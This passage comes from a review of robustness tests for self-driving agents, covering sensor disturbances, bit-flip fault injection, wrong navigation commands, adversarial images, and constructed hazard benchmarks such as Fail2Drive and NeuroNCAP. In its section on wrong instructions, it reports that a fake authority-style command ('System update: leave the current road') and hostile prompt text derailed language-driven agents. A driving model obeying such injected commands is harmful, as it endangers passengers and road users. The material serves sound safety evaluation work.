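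OpenEMMA has the best ratio of all, which Liao and colleagues attribute to its collision rate already being so high with clean images that it had little room to get worse. VAD's ratio is more than twice as high, even though it collided less often than OpenEMMA with clean images and, on average, with disturbed ones. Choosing between the two by ratio alone would therefore favor the model that collides more often.

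The relative drop in a driving score helps an engineer find out which input an agent depends on, but it hides how well the agent drives. An agent whose score falls from 10 points to 9 in the rain keeps 90 per cent of it, while one that falls from 90 to 60 keeps only 67 per cent but still drives far better in the rain. LBC's high average ratio in the S-RAF tests is another example. Studies therefore need to report the scores both with and without the disturbance.

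The language-driven models' advantage calls for caution for two other reasons. UniAD's clean rate of 0.13 per cent is only about seven of the 5,689 moments, so a few more or fewer would change its ratio considerably. Liao and colleagues also built their own versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from the published papers, so the results may not apply to the original models.

OpenEMMA may also have made little use of its camera. It receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, and its average distance from the recorded path was between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six disturbances, up from 0.95. A model that mostly continued the car's previous motion would produce similar numbers. Such a model can appear robust in an open-loop test even though it would fail to react to a pedestrian on the road.

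### Disturbing a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself at 20 km/h. The tests took place on a 450-metre public street with curves and parked cars, but no lane markings or junctions.

The researchers tested two driving systems: a small end-to-end network that steered from camera images and had been trained on the same street, and Autoware Mini, a modular system that in this test used lidar to detect obstacles. They assembled 72 disturbances, 41 for the camera and 31 for the lidar, and left out those that took too long to compute in a moving car. Some published models of snow took more than 20 seconds to process a single lidar scan, so the researchers wrote faster approximations.

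A run counted as a failure in any of five cases:

- The steering swung so wildly at the start that the run could not begin.
- The car turned too little in a bend.
- It turned too sharply.
- It drifted off a straight stretch of road.
- It hit an obstacle, usually a parked car.

The team began each test at the highest severity and tried a lower one only after a failure, which saved time on the road. But they did only 119 runs, about one per setting, so chance could have decided individual results.

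Snowflakes and frost impaired the camera system most; it completed its route only at the lowest of five severities. Sun glare, false colours and black patches were nearly as bad, and the system succeeded only at the second-lowest severity. The lidar system failed at every severity under six disturbances, including approximated fog and rain and a misaligned sensor. Most of its failures were collisions.

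Before the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the same disturbances to recorded data, but the results poorly predicted how the car drove. In the recorded data, heavy image compression caused less than half the average steering error of simulated raindrops (a mean squared error of 0.35 compared with 0.80). On the road, however, the car turned too sharply at the three highest levels of compression but completed the route with the heaviest simulated raindrops.

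In the lidar tests too, the disturbance that removed more detections did less harm to the driving. Randomly thinning out the laser points removed 26 per cent of detections on recorded data, but the car still finished. Adding noise only to the points on other vehicles removed 3 per cent, and the car crashed at every severity. Parked vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared in the system's detections from one frame to the next. Such a gap barely changes an average over a recording, but the planner may choose a path through the undetected car.

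Across all camera settings, steering error on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road. None of the five most harmful settings on recorded data were among the five most harmful on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. A developer who used recorded data to choose a few disturbances for road testing would therefore miss most of the worst ones.

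These disturbances were simulated, although the car was real. In a separate experiment, the team drove the camera system three times in each of four real conditions, with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops on the windscreen, in low sun and on a wet road. The original network completed one of the twelve runs. It failed all three runs with real raindrops, although it had coped with the strongest simulated ones. The two experiments used different stretches of the street on different days, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they give little support for using simulated raindrops in place of real ones.

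The team then retrained the network on images with synthetic disturbances, and it completed all twelve runs. So crude synthetic disturbances can help in training even when they predict failures poorly. The network trained and drove on one street, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not repeat the tests in a simulator, so their results can't show whether CARLA would have predicted the failures better than recorded data did.

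### Faults inside the computer

A driving agent can also fail when its sensors work correctly, if its data arrive late or its computer makes an error. Engineers study such failures with fault injection, deliberately introducing errors into a running system and observing the effects. The method is much older than driverless cars. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites GOOFI, a general-purpose tool from 2001, and two early systems for autonomous vehicles, AVFI (2018) and Kayotee (2019). The paper's own framework injects false perceptions without tying them to a particular component, so testers can study how these errors affect driving before they know which component might cause them.

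*FaultGene* (2026) describes tests that inject faults while the driving software runs on physical computing hardware. The testers delay sensor data by a set amount and treat readings that arrive too late as lost. At 50 km/h, a delay of 100 milliseconds makes the agent place a stationary pedestrian 1.4 metres too far away. The testers can also shift a sensor's assumed position or angle, and flip individual bits in the main processor or graphics card.

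The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. Computers commonly store a network's weights as 32-bit numbers. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38, which can make everything the network calculates from it meaningless.

Random flips will therefore often be harmless, and a tester could run thousands without seeing a crash. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) instead presents a method for finding the most damaging ones. It tests openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance product that needs human supervision, connected to CARLA so that errors affect the driving. The method selects the 100 network weights it ranks as most important, looks for the pairs of bits that do the most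 damage when flipped, and searches for the worst moment to flip them in a 60-second drive.

A search for the most harmful bit flips can find dangerous weaknesses in few runs, and engineers can then protect those parts of memory. It doesn't estimate how often a car would crash from memory errors, because the tester deliberately picks the worst bits. Estimating that would require random flips at a realistic rate, or a way to correct for the selection.

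### Wrong instructions

Navigation systems can also make mistakes, such as telling a car to turn into a closed street or missing a junction. Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, built an early test of how agents respond. They gave five agents wrong commands at T-junctions in CARLA, with no other traffic. Half of the 60 trials used a command to go in a direction where there was no road, and the other half used the ordinary "follow lane" command, as if there were no junction.

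A sensible driver would stop before the junction or take one of the available roads. The team counted a trial as unsafe if the agent hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction.

| Agent | Trips completed with correct commands, training town | Same, new town | Unsafe trials with wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent given exact labels for road, lines and so on | 100% | 100% | 35 of 60 |
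| LBC | 100% | 98% | 23 of 60 |
| Agent using camera images | 82% | 49% | 16 of 60 |
| MaRLn | 100% | 100% | 13 of 60 |
| Agent using camera images, also trained to label them | 90% | 78% | 3 of 60 |

The agent with a perfect record under correct commands did worst under wrong ones. Carton and colleagues suspect that it relied entirely on lane markings, which its input always showed perfectly, so it would begin an impossible turn and then have no markings to line up with. The safest agent was well short of perfect in ordinary driving. Five agents are too few to establish a trade-off, but the result shows that a high success rate with correct commands is no evidence of safe behaviour with wrong ones.

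The trials also do not show whether the safest agent understood the road or gave less weight to commands. The design of *PlanContext* (2026) helps to distinguish the two. Some of its altered commands are valid, such as turning left instead of going straight at a junction where both are possible. Others come too early, refer to a road that does not exist, or arrive after the car has committed to a turn. An agent that ignored all commands would handle these three kinds well but fail on the valid ones.

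Agents built on language models accept instructions as whole sentences, which allows more kinds of error. *ICR-Drive* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of two such agents, LMDrive and BEVDriver, with paraphrased, ambiguous, garbled and misleading instructions. Only the wording changed between runs, while the route and the simulator's random seed stayed the same. Rewording an instruction without changing its goal mostly affected when the car began a manoeuvre and how precisely it drove. A misleading instruction worded as if it came from an authority, such as "System update: leave the current road", could make the agent abandon its route.

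An earlier result in *BEVDriver* (2025) seems to contradict this. The same two agents scored worse when misleading instructions were removed from the test. *BEVDriver* suggests this could be because the agents do better when they receive instructions more often. Removing the misleading instructions may therefore have changed both the wording and the frequency of the instructions. The paired runs in *ICR-Drive* avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about the effect of wording.

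Liao and colleagues also tampered with the text given to language-driven models in their open-loop test. When they deleted words, as might happen if part of a message were lost, the collision rate of RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar rose from 0.14 to 0.63 per cent. When they inserted hostile text into the prompt, the same model failed to produce a usable path at 2,916 of the 5,689 moments, just over half.

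Its MCC value for this attack is nevertheless 101 per cent, almost the same as if there had been no attack. The collision rate, which covers only usable paths, fell from 0.14 to 0.10 per cent. The penalty for invalid outputs, which can at most double the result, roughly cancelled this fall. In a moving car, the outcome would depend on what the rest of the software does when it receives no path, which an open-loop test of the model does not examine. After the team adapted the model using 32 sample scenes, only 32 outputs were unusable.

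### Misleading images and the rest of the agent

Wong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked three CARLA leaderboard agents (NEAT, TCP and Rails) by placing images in the simulated town that were meant to mislead the agents' neural networks. They ran the complete, unmodified agents and judged the attacks by what the car did, whereas many earlier researchers had tested such images on a network alone. Without the images, all three agents drove the two test stretches without an infraction.

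Attempts to make the car stop succeeded against all three agents, but attempts to make it leave its lane failed against NEAT and TCP. Although the images changed the path that each network predicted, other parts of the agent overrode the prediction. In TCP, this was a rule about the next satellite-navigation target, and the car left its lane only after the team switched that rule off. NEAT stayed on course even without its rule, probably because of its controller. From the routes in the test town, the team calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations.

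A test of the networks alone would have counted these attempts as successful attacks. The complete agents were safer than their networks, but only against errors that the rules happened to cover. Those rules correct the car's direction but did not prevent a false stop, which can cause a rear-end collision on a fast road.

The protection may also have a drawback, because the rule depends on satellite positioning, and NEAT performed poorly in the S-RAF tests when that signal was noisy. The Carnegie Mellon experiments covered only two places in one town and camera-only agents from 2021 and 2022, so they don't show how often such rules would protect a current agent.

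The team also placed an image of random noise in front of TCP, and the car drove past it normally, whereas the deliberately misleading image stopped it in all three repetitions. A simplified calculation shows why the effects can differ so much. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 10,000 equally weighted inputs, and a disturbance changes each input by the same tiny amount, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total is typically √10,000, or 100, times the effect of one change. If every change pushes the output the same way, the total is 10,000 times that effect, a hundred times as large as with random changes. Real networks are not simple sums, but random changes tend to cancel out in them too.

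For the same reason, more tests with random noise don't solve the problem. If an agent passes 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate under that kind of noise is below 0.3 per cent. But that is very little evidence about whether someone could find an image that makes the agent fail.

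## Constructed rare scenarios

Disturbance tests change an agent's sensors, computer or instructions. Other researchers instead put something unusual on the road because, as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out, the common CARLA benchmarks have overlapping training and test scenarios and use a small set of objects.

Tests on recorded drives can also overstate a planner's ability when its training drives pass through the test locations. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares planners trained this way with planners trained on a geographic split, which keeps the test locations out of training. At a wide intersection in Boston without lane markings, two planners that had trained on drives across it followed the path of those drives, and each scored 0.90 out of 1. When one of them, LTF, was trained on the geographic split instead, it turned right, went outside the drivable area, and scored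 0.

### Fail2Drive and its paired routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive in April 2026. It consists of 100 pairs of routes in one CARLA town, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, starting points and traffic settings. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other contains a change that CARLA's standard scenarios do not include. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes in four categories:

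| Category | What the agent should do | Examples | Mean change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drive on as usual | Roadworks in the opposite lane; a crowd on the pavement; a picture of a child on a bus stop | −4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | Slow down or stop | An animal in place of a pedestrian; a braking car without brake lights | −7.2% |
| Visual, lateral | Steer around something | A car parked at an odd angle; roadworks without the usual sign | −33.6% |
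| Behaviour | Do something absent from training | Wait at a fully blocked road; stay behind people walking in the lane | −53.6% |

The last column covers HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0, the four agents that drove the ordinary routes well. The harmonic mean of driving score D and success rate S is 2DS / (D + S), so it is zero whenever an agent completes no route successfully.

The team tested seven learned agents and drove every route three times:

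| Agent | Driving score, ordinary / shifted | Success rate, ordinary / shifted | Relative change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 / 24.5 | 39.1% / 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 47.5 / 44.0 | 36.3% / 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 53.0 / 51.2 | 52.0% / 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 74.1 / 67.1 | 70.7% / 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 82.6 / 71.7 | 79.3% / 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TF++ | 83.3 / 75.4 | 78.5% / 61.1% | −22.2% |
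| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 87.8 / 73.3 | 85.0% / 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (privileged, rule-based) | 95.6 / 94.0 | 97.0% / 95.3% | −1.8% |

The success rate of the seven learned agents fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8 per cent. The driving score fell by only 8.6 per cent, because an agent that hits a vehicle and then finishes the route still keeps about 60 of its 100 points.

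TCP's driving score is lower than its success rate, which should be impossible if a successful route always earns 100 points. Slow driving probably lowers the score without counting as a failure.

Weak agents again look steady in relative terms. TCP's driving score barely fell, but it was already low. UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84 per cent, from about 7 to 13, when the agent had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles.

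### Blocked roads, printed walls and missing cones

In one class of scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the agent has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5 per cent, even though it receives the exact position of every object. TF++ had the smallest drop, at 26.7 per cent. In one collision, TF++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed.

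Another class puts a large wall across the road. Four of the five walls show a photograph of a driving scene, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. All four of the better agents fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to 0. The pictures can't fully explain these failures, because the agents also failed at the fifth wall, which shows plain brick. TF++ also has a lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

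When people were walking in the lane, SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of runs, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It often generated text describing a car or cyclist that did not exist, which Gerstenecker and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the language in its training data.

The construction sites show most precisely which cues the agents rely on. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed but the large warning sign was left in place. TF++ depended on the sign and fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would normally be. These agents had evidently learned that certain objects signal a lane change, but not to check whether the lane was free.

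Some failures were not dangerous. Putting snow or stickers on stop signs raised SimLingo's stop-sign infractions from 6 to 33 per cent of runs. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

### What pairing can isolate

If an agent passes a van parked parallel to the kerb but hits the same van parked at an angle in the same place, the angle probably caused the collision. If the two cases came from unrelated sets of routes, sharper bends or denser traffic could also explain the difference.

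Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79 of 100 ordinary routes and 55 of 100 shifted ones. If the two sets of routes are unrelated, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 24-point difference is about 13 points. If the routes are paired and the only changes in outcome are 24 successes that became failures, the margin is about 8 points.

When an animal replaces a pedestrian who crosses in the ordinary route, the only change is what crosses the road. Three of the four behaviour classes (the blocked road, the wall and the people walking in the lane) instead add a hazard to an ordinary route that has none. The fourth adds a crossing pedestrian to a construction site. All four therefore compare a harder situation with an easier one, so the 53.6 per cent fall combines the effects of novelty and difficulty. Even an agent trained on hundreds of blocked roads would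 probably do worse there than on an empty road. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one copy of an agent with blocked roads and another without them, then test both on new blocked roads.

PDMLite-F2D, the rule-based privileged driver, succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the shifted routes, so nearly all of them are solvable. This success rate is a weaker indication of how hard the routes are, because the team had extended the driver's rules to cover the new scenarios, and the driver is given the exact position of every object.

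With 100 pairs spread over 17 classes, each class has only about six. The results for a missing cone or sign come from even fewer. A drop from 100 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance, but moderate changes within a class could easily be noise.

### Later scores on Fail2Drive

Teams can submit results to a public leaderboard linked from the project page of Fail2Drive. Published success rates on the shifted routes rose quickly in 2026:

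| Agent | Success, ordinary routes | Success, shifted routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | −10% |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 99.0% | 94.0% | −5% |

The newer networks do better than TF++ on both kinds of route, but their success rate falls by about the same proportion when the situation changes. The drop is smaller only in the last two rows, where researchers added software that checks or replaces the network's plans.

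*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes one such layer. It looks for objects that the network missed and scores each planned path with fixed rules. If no path passes, a large language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle. An ablation on a different agent, SparseDriveV2, shows what each part contributes, averaged over ordinary and shifted routes:

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
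|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With checks and better object detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The version with the highest success rate collides almost three times as often as the one without recovery manoeuvres. The more cautious version fails more routes because it stops and stays put, but on many roads stopping is less harmful than colliding. The language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and CARLA does not count that time.

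ROSE-Drive's result needs caution for a different reason. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes. Huang and colleagues did not retrain any network on them, but, as on Bench2Drive, coding agents revised the rest of the system, this time using 68 of the 200 routes. This seems contrary to the purpose of a held-out test. Before any work on Fail2Drive, however, ROSE-Drive had already raised AutoMoT's success rate over all 200 routes from 64 to 82 per cent. The final version reached 89 per cent, so most of the gain came before the developers had used the benchmark. On the 132 routes kept out of development, the final version raised the rate from 69 to 95 per cent, although those routes were easier to begin with and probably include many of the same scenario classes as the other 68.

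*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) reports that a simpler rule-based guard raised TFv6's success rate on shifted routes by 15.0 per cent but its driving score by only 0.6 per cent, so the guard's measured benefit depends heavily on the metric. Without the guard, TFv6's harmonic mean was 18.4 per cent lower on shifted routes than on ordinary ones. With the guard, the gap was 9.8 per cent. Some of that reduction came from worse driving on the ordinary routes, where the harmonic mean fell by 2.3 points. Measured against TFv6's original score on those routes, the loss would be about 12 per cent.

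### Safe2Drive and the SafeDriving Score

In *Safe2Drive*, published in June 2026, Sahu, Panda and colleagues chose hazards that city drivers meet routinely, unlike painted walls. Of their 100 CARLA routes, 75 have work zones, 10 have jaywalkers and 15 have hidden road users, including a child behind a stationary bus. They tested two agents without retraining them: SimLingo and the LEAD project's TFv6 agent, which they call LEAD.

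| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score on Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score on Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| – work zones | 39.11 | 33.29 |
| – jaywalkers | 40.64 | 55.76 |
| – hidden road users | 43.66 | 69.71 |
| Success rate on Safe2Drive | 37% | 48% |
| Routes with a collision | 43% | 45% |

LEAD's score fell by 55 points and SimLingo's by 44, but the two benchmarks use different roads and traffic. Without pairs of scenarios that differ only in the hazard, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the hazards rather than the routes. Sahu and colleagues don't report a run by a privileged driver, so some routes may be impossible to drive without a collision.

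In one example, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. SimLingo's camera showed the child 0.65 seconds before the car hit them at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, the car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs about 6.2 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes instantly. On a wet road, braking could only have reduced the impact speed. LEAD had 1.2 seconds, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. Both agents reacted badly, though a driving score cannot show whether a good reaction would have prevented the collision.

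Some of the detailed figures conflict. LEAD is listed as succeeding on 40 per cent of the jaywalking routes and colliding on 70 per cent of them. A route with a collision cannot count as a success under Bench2Drive's rules, so the two figures should not add up to more than 100 per cent. SimLingo's jaywalking results and both agents' results for hidden road users have the same problem.

Sahu and colleagues argue that the driving score ignores too much unsafe behaviour, and propose a SafeDriving Score (SDS). It starts with a safe score for each route:

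safe score = R × Π p × 0.8^a × 0.95^b × 0.9^c

- R is the route's score before penalties. The published formula labels it the route's driving score, but that would presumably count every infraction twice, so route completion is the more likely meaning.
- Π p is the product of the usual infraction factors, with a harsher factor of 0.5 for hitting cones and other work-zone objects.
- a is the number of collisions that the car did not brake for at all in the preceding 20 time steps, or one second.
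- b and c count the stretches where the car strayed too far from its lane, using limits of 0.25 and 0.65 metres.

The average safe score is then multiplied by an average comfort score:

SDS = mean safe score × mean comfort

An agent that hits a pedestrian without braking keeps 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of the route's points. If it brakes lightly in the last second before the collision, it keeps 50 per cent. Like the driving score, the formula does not account for impact speed.

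| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Mean safe score | 36.88 | 37.58 |
| Mean comfort | 0.321 | 0.406 |
| SafeDriving Score | 11.85 | 15.27 |

The added safety penalties lower LEAD's score by only 3 points. Comfort lowers it by another 25, so almost nine-tenths of the fall from 39.95 to 11.85 is unrelated to collisions, cones or leaving the lane. Comfort also accounts for most of the difference between the agents. SimLingo's mean safe score is 2 per cent higher than LEAD's, but its SDS is 29 per cent higher.

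The comfort factor, like Bench2Drive's comfort score, is the share of 20-step segments with smooth motion. The audit by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that standing still raises scores based on such segments, and LEAD got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes. The mean safe score or the collision rate is a better guide to safety here than SDS.

### Collision courses in scenes rebuilt from recordings

An agent that fails in CARLA may be reacting to the artificial graphics. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) avoids much of this problem by rebuilding 14 recorded street scenes from nuScenes with a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene from recorded images and can then render it from new viewpoints. The simulator renders what the cameras would see, the agent plans a path, a controller and a simple model of the car carry it out, and the simulator renders the next view.

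The team then placed another vehicle on a collision course with the agent, in scenarios modeled on Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash tests. In stationary scenarios, the other vehicle stands in the agent's lane. In frontal scenarios, it drifts into the lane from the opposite direction, and in side scenarios, it crosses the agent's path. If the agent keeps its speed and steering, it will crash after about four seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle.

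Unlike CARLA's driving score, the NeuroNCAP score takes impact speed into account. An agent gets 5 points if it avoids the collision. Otherwise it gets

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)

where v_i is the relative speed at impact and v_r is what that speed would have been without any reaction. Suppose two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, so that v_r is 100 km/h. If the agent brakes to a standstill and the other car still hits it, v_i is 50 km/h and the agent scores 2.

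The team tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from detected objects. This step is normally part of UniAD but not VAD. A third, deliberately simple agent used UniAD's object detection, drove straight ahead and braked if anything was less than two seconds away.

| Collision rate | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
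| UniAD with correction (normal) | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD without correction (normal) | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

UniAD crashed into a stationary car in 88 per cent of runs, while a one-line rule using UniAD's detections crashed in fewer than 10 per cent. UniAD detected the car in 97 to 98 per cent of cases at distances of 5 to 25 metres. Poor images are therefore unlikely to explain the crashes, and the fault must lie mainly in turning detections into a plan. In a further check of the images, UniAD's plans for the same drives had an average error over three seconds of 1.16 metres with the original recordings and 1.24 metres with rendered images.

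The correction step sometimes made things worse. It moves each point of the path separately, and in some runs it steered the car into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

UniAD and VAD are older agents, but *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports a similar fault in Alpamayo-1.5, a recent vision-language-action model. The model's visual representation and written reasoning both contained evidence of the hazard, but this evidence had little influence on braking. When the researchers fed the missing constraint into the step that generates the path, the model produced safe braking plans. The share of plans that intruded on the obstacle's footprint fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, and there were no more collisions in closed-loop tests.

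Other teams have improved on the original NeuroNCAP results. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a frontal score of 2.38, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained agents on 100 constructed near-collisions, each paired with a safe response. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, but UniAD improved only slightly, despite much better open-loop results. SparseDrive's gain may be somewhat overstated. The team kept the version from the second of five training rounds because its closed-loop performance peaked there. If they measured that performance on NeuroNCAP, they used the same test to choose the agent and to evaluate it.

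NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians because its renderer can move only rigid objects, so it cannot test hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. It also cannot reproduce rain accurately, and its images degrade when another vehicle gets very close, as happens just before a collision. The other vehicle follows a fixed path and does not brake to avoid a collision.

### NavSafe-∞ and other photorealistic tests of 2026

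NavSafe-∞ is a larger test of this kind. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes it as 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories, all derived from recorded drives.

*AutoAgent0* reports success rates for eight agents driving on their own, ranging from 21.0 per cent for DiffusionDrive to 50.7 per cent for DrivoR. No agent scored above 43.3 on the measure that appears to cover conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Adding AutoAgent0 to SparseDriveV2 raised its success rate from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0. Current agents still fail in roughly half or more of these scenarios, which use images much closer to real ones than CARLA's. The routes have no matching versions without the hazard, so the results do not show what each agent would have done in its absence.

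A higher average score can hide a decline in safety. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* also tested a method for choosing among eight candidate paths on 100 rebuilt scenes in another simulator, AlpaSim. The average score rose and the car left the road less often, but collisions became slightly more frequent.

Realistic images alone do not make a test demanding either. *Driving on Memory* (2026) evaluates an agent that drives from memory, without cameras, on the photorealistic benchmark HUGSIM. The agent scored 32.2 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent for a similar agent with cameras. The paper attributes the small difference to limited interaction with other traffic. An agent that cannot see pedestrians should fail a safety test badly, so a benchmark on which it scores almost as well as an agent with cameras must contain few situations that require them.

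### How the choice of hazards shapes the result

Constructed scenarios provide the clearest evidence so far of why an agent fails. Engineers can use a missing cone, a brick wall or a stationary car with a known position to tell whether the agent failed to see the hazard or failed to act on it, and they can repeat the test after a repair.

Average scores on constructed scenarios depend on how many of each kind the designers included. Three-quarters of Safe2Drive's scenarios are work zones, and LEAD and SimLingo score almost the same, at 39.95 and 41.00. If the three types of hazard counted equally, LEAD would score 41 and SimLingo 53. Neither weighting reflects how often a car encounters these hazards, the f(s) in the formula for expected harm.

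Fail2Drive's scenarios include crocodiles and walls with photographs of roads on them. An agent that hits such a wall every time causes no additional harm if its service area has no such walls. The failure is still a warning, because the agent could also ignore other unfamiliar objects, such as a load that has fallen off a truck.

Gerstenecker and colleagues call robustness in CARLA a necessary but insufficient condition for robustness in the real world. "Necessary" seems too strong, since an agent trained on real streets might fail in CARLA because of the simulator's graphics. Ljungbergh and colleagues hold that a model should count as unsafe unless it handles all their scenarios. That standard is persuasive for a stationary car in the lane, which every driver eventually meets, but less so for an oncoming car that leaves four seconds to react, where even a careful human would sometimes crash.

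Designing scenarios by hand is also slow, as *Gen-NCAP* notes, and people can only include the dangers they think of. The paper proposes generating scenarios by machine.

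## Automated search for failures and estimates of their probability

A computer can generate scenarios much faster than a person can design them, and it can search specifically for those in which an agent crashes. If a search makes an agent crash in 900 of 1,000 attempts, it provides 900 crashes to investigate, but 90 per cent is not an estimate of the agent's crash rate in ordinary driving, because the search selected dangerous situations. Estimating risk requires the frequency of each situation, f(s), as well as the probability that the agent fails in it, p(s).

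### How a search provokes a collision

Most methods change what another road user does until the ego vehicle hits it. Almost any agent will crash if another car can swerve into it without warning, so the search also has to keep the other car's movements plausible. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, do this with recorded traffic:

1. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths while the agent drives, and the software saves the agent's path.
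2. A prediction model trained on real traffic proposes 32 paths that one of the other vehicles could have taken, each with a probability.
3. The software scores these paths and picks the best one.
4. The scene runs again with the other vehicle on that path. The agent drives afresh and can brake or swerve.

The score of a path is

score = p × c^w × e^(−uJ), with c = γ^(t−1)

where p is the path's probability, t is the time step at which it first meets the agent's saved path, and J measures how jerky the motion is. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher. The weights w and u set the balance between aggression and smoothness.

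Suppose γ is 0.9 and both weights are 1. A fairly ordinary lane change (p = 0.10, J = 0.2) that leads to a collision at step 5 scores 0.054. A violent swerve (p = 0.01, J = 0.8) that hits the agent at step 2 scores 0.004. The search picks the lane change, even though the swerve causes a crash sooner.

Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on 500 recorded traffic segments. With ordinary traffic, UniAD completed 87 per cent of the segments and VAD 81 per cent. When one vehicle followed a chosen path, completion fell to 40 per cent for UniAD and 41 per cent for VAD.

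The team blames the agents rather than the computer-generated camera images, but the images may have contributed. UniAD's object-detection score was 18.5 on generated images and 37.9 on the originals. Both conditions used generated images, so poor detection can't explain the whole drop, though it matters more when another car is on a collision course. The team also did not check whether a good driver could have avoided the crashes.

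### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing makes plausibility the goal of the search. It treats a simulation as a sequence of random events, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor misjudging a distance, and looks for the sequence that maximises

Σ log P(x_t), provided that the sequence ends in a failure

where P(x_t) is the probability of the event at time t. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If one crash needs a single 1-in-1,000 event and another needs three 1-in-100 events, their probabilities are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and the search should return the first.

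Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, which takes many simulation runs. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation Using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) reduced the amount of computation. They found failures in a crude, fast simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one.

It makes sense to repair the most likely failure first, but its probability is not the total probability of failure. In the example, 10,000 different crashes, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, would together be ten times as likely as the crash the search returned.

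### SafeBench and the effect of selection

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of search methods. It applied four methods in CARLA to eight types of pre-crash situation from a list by the US road safety agency, with ten routes for each type. Learning-to-Collide uses reinforcement learning to choose where other road users start. AdvSim alters the paths of nearby vehicles, using earlier results to choose the next trial. Carla Scenario Generator tries a grid of settings for rule-based scenarios. Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for harmful paths within limits set by traffic rules and physics.

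These methods produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran four driving agents on all of them and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed.

| Method | Collision rate before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
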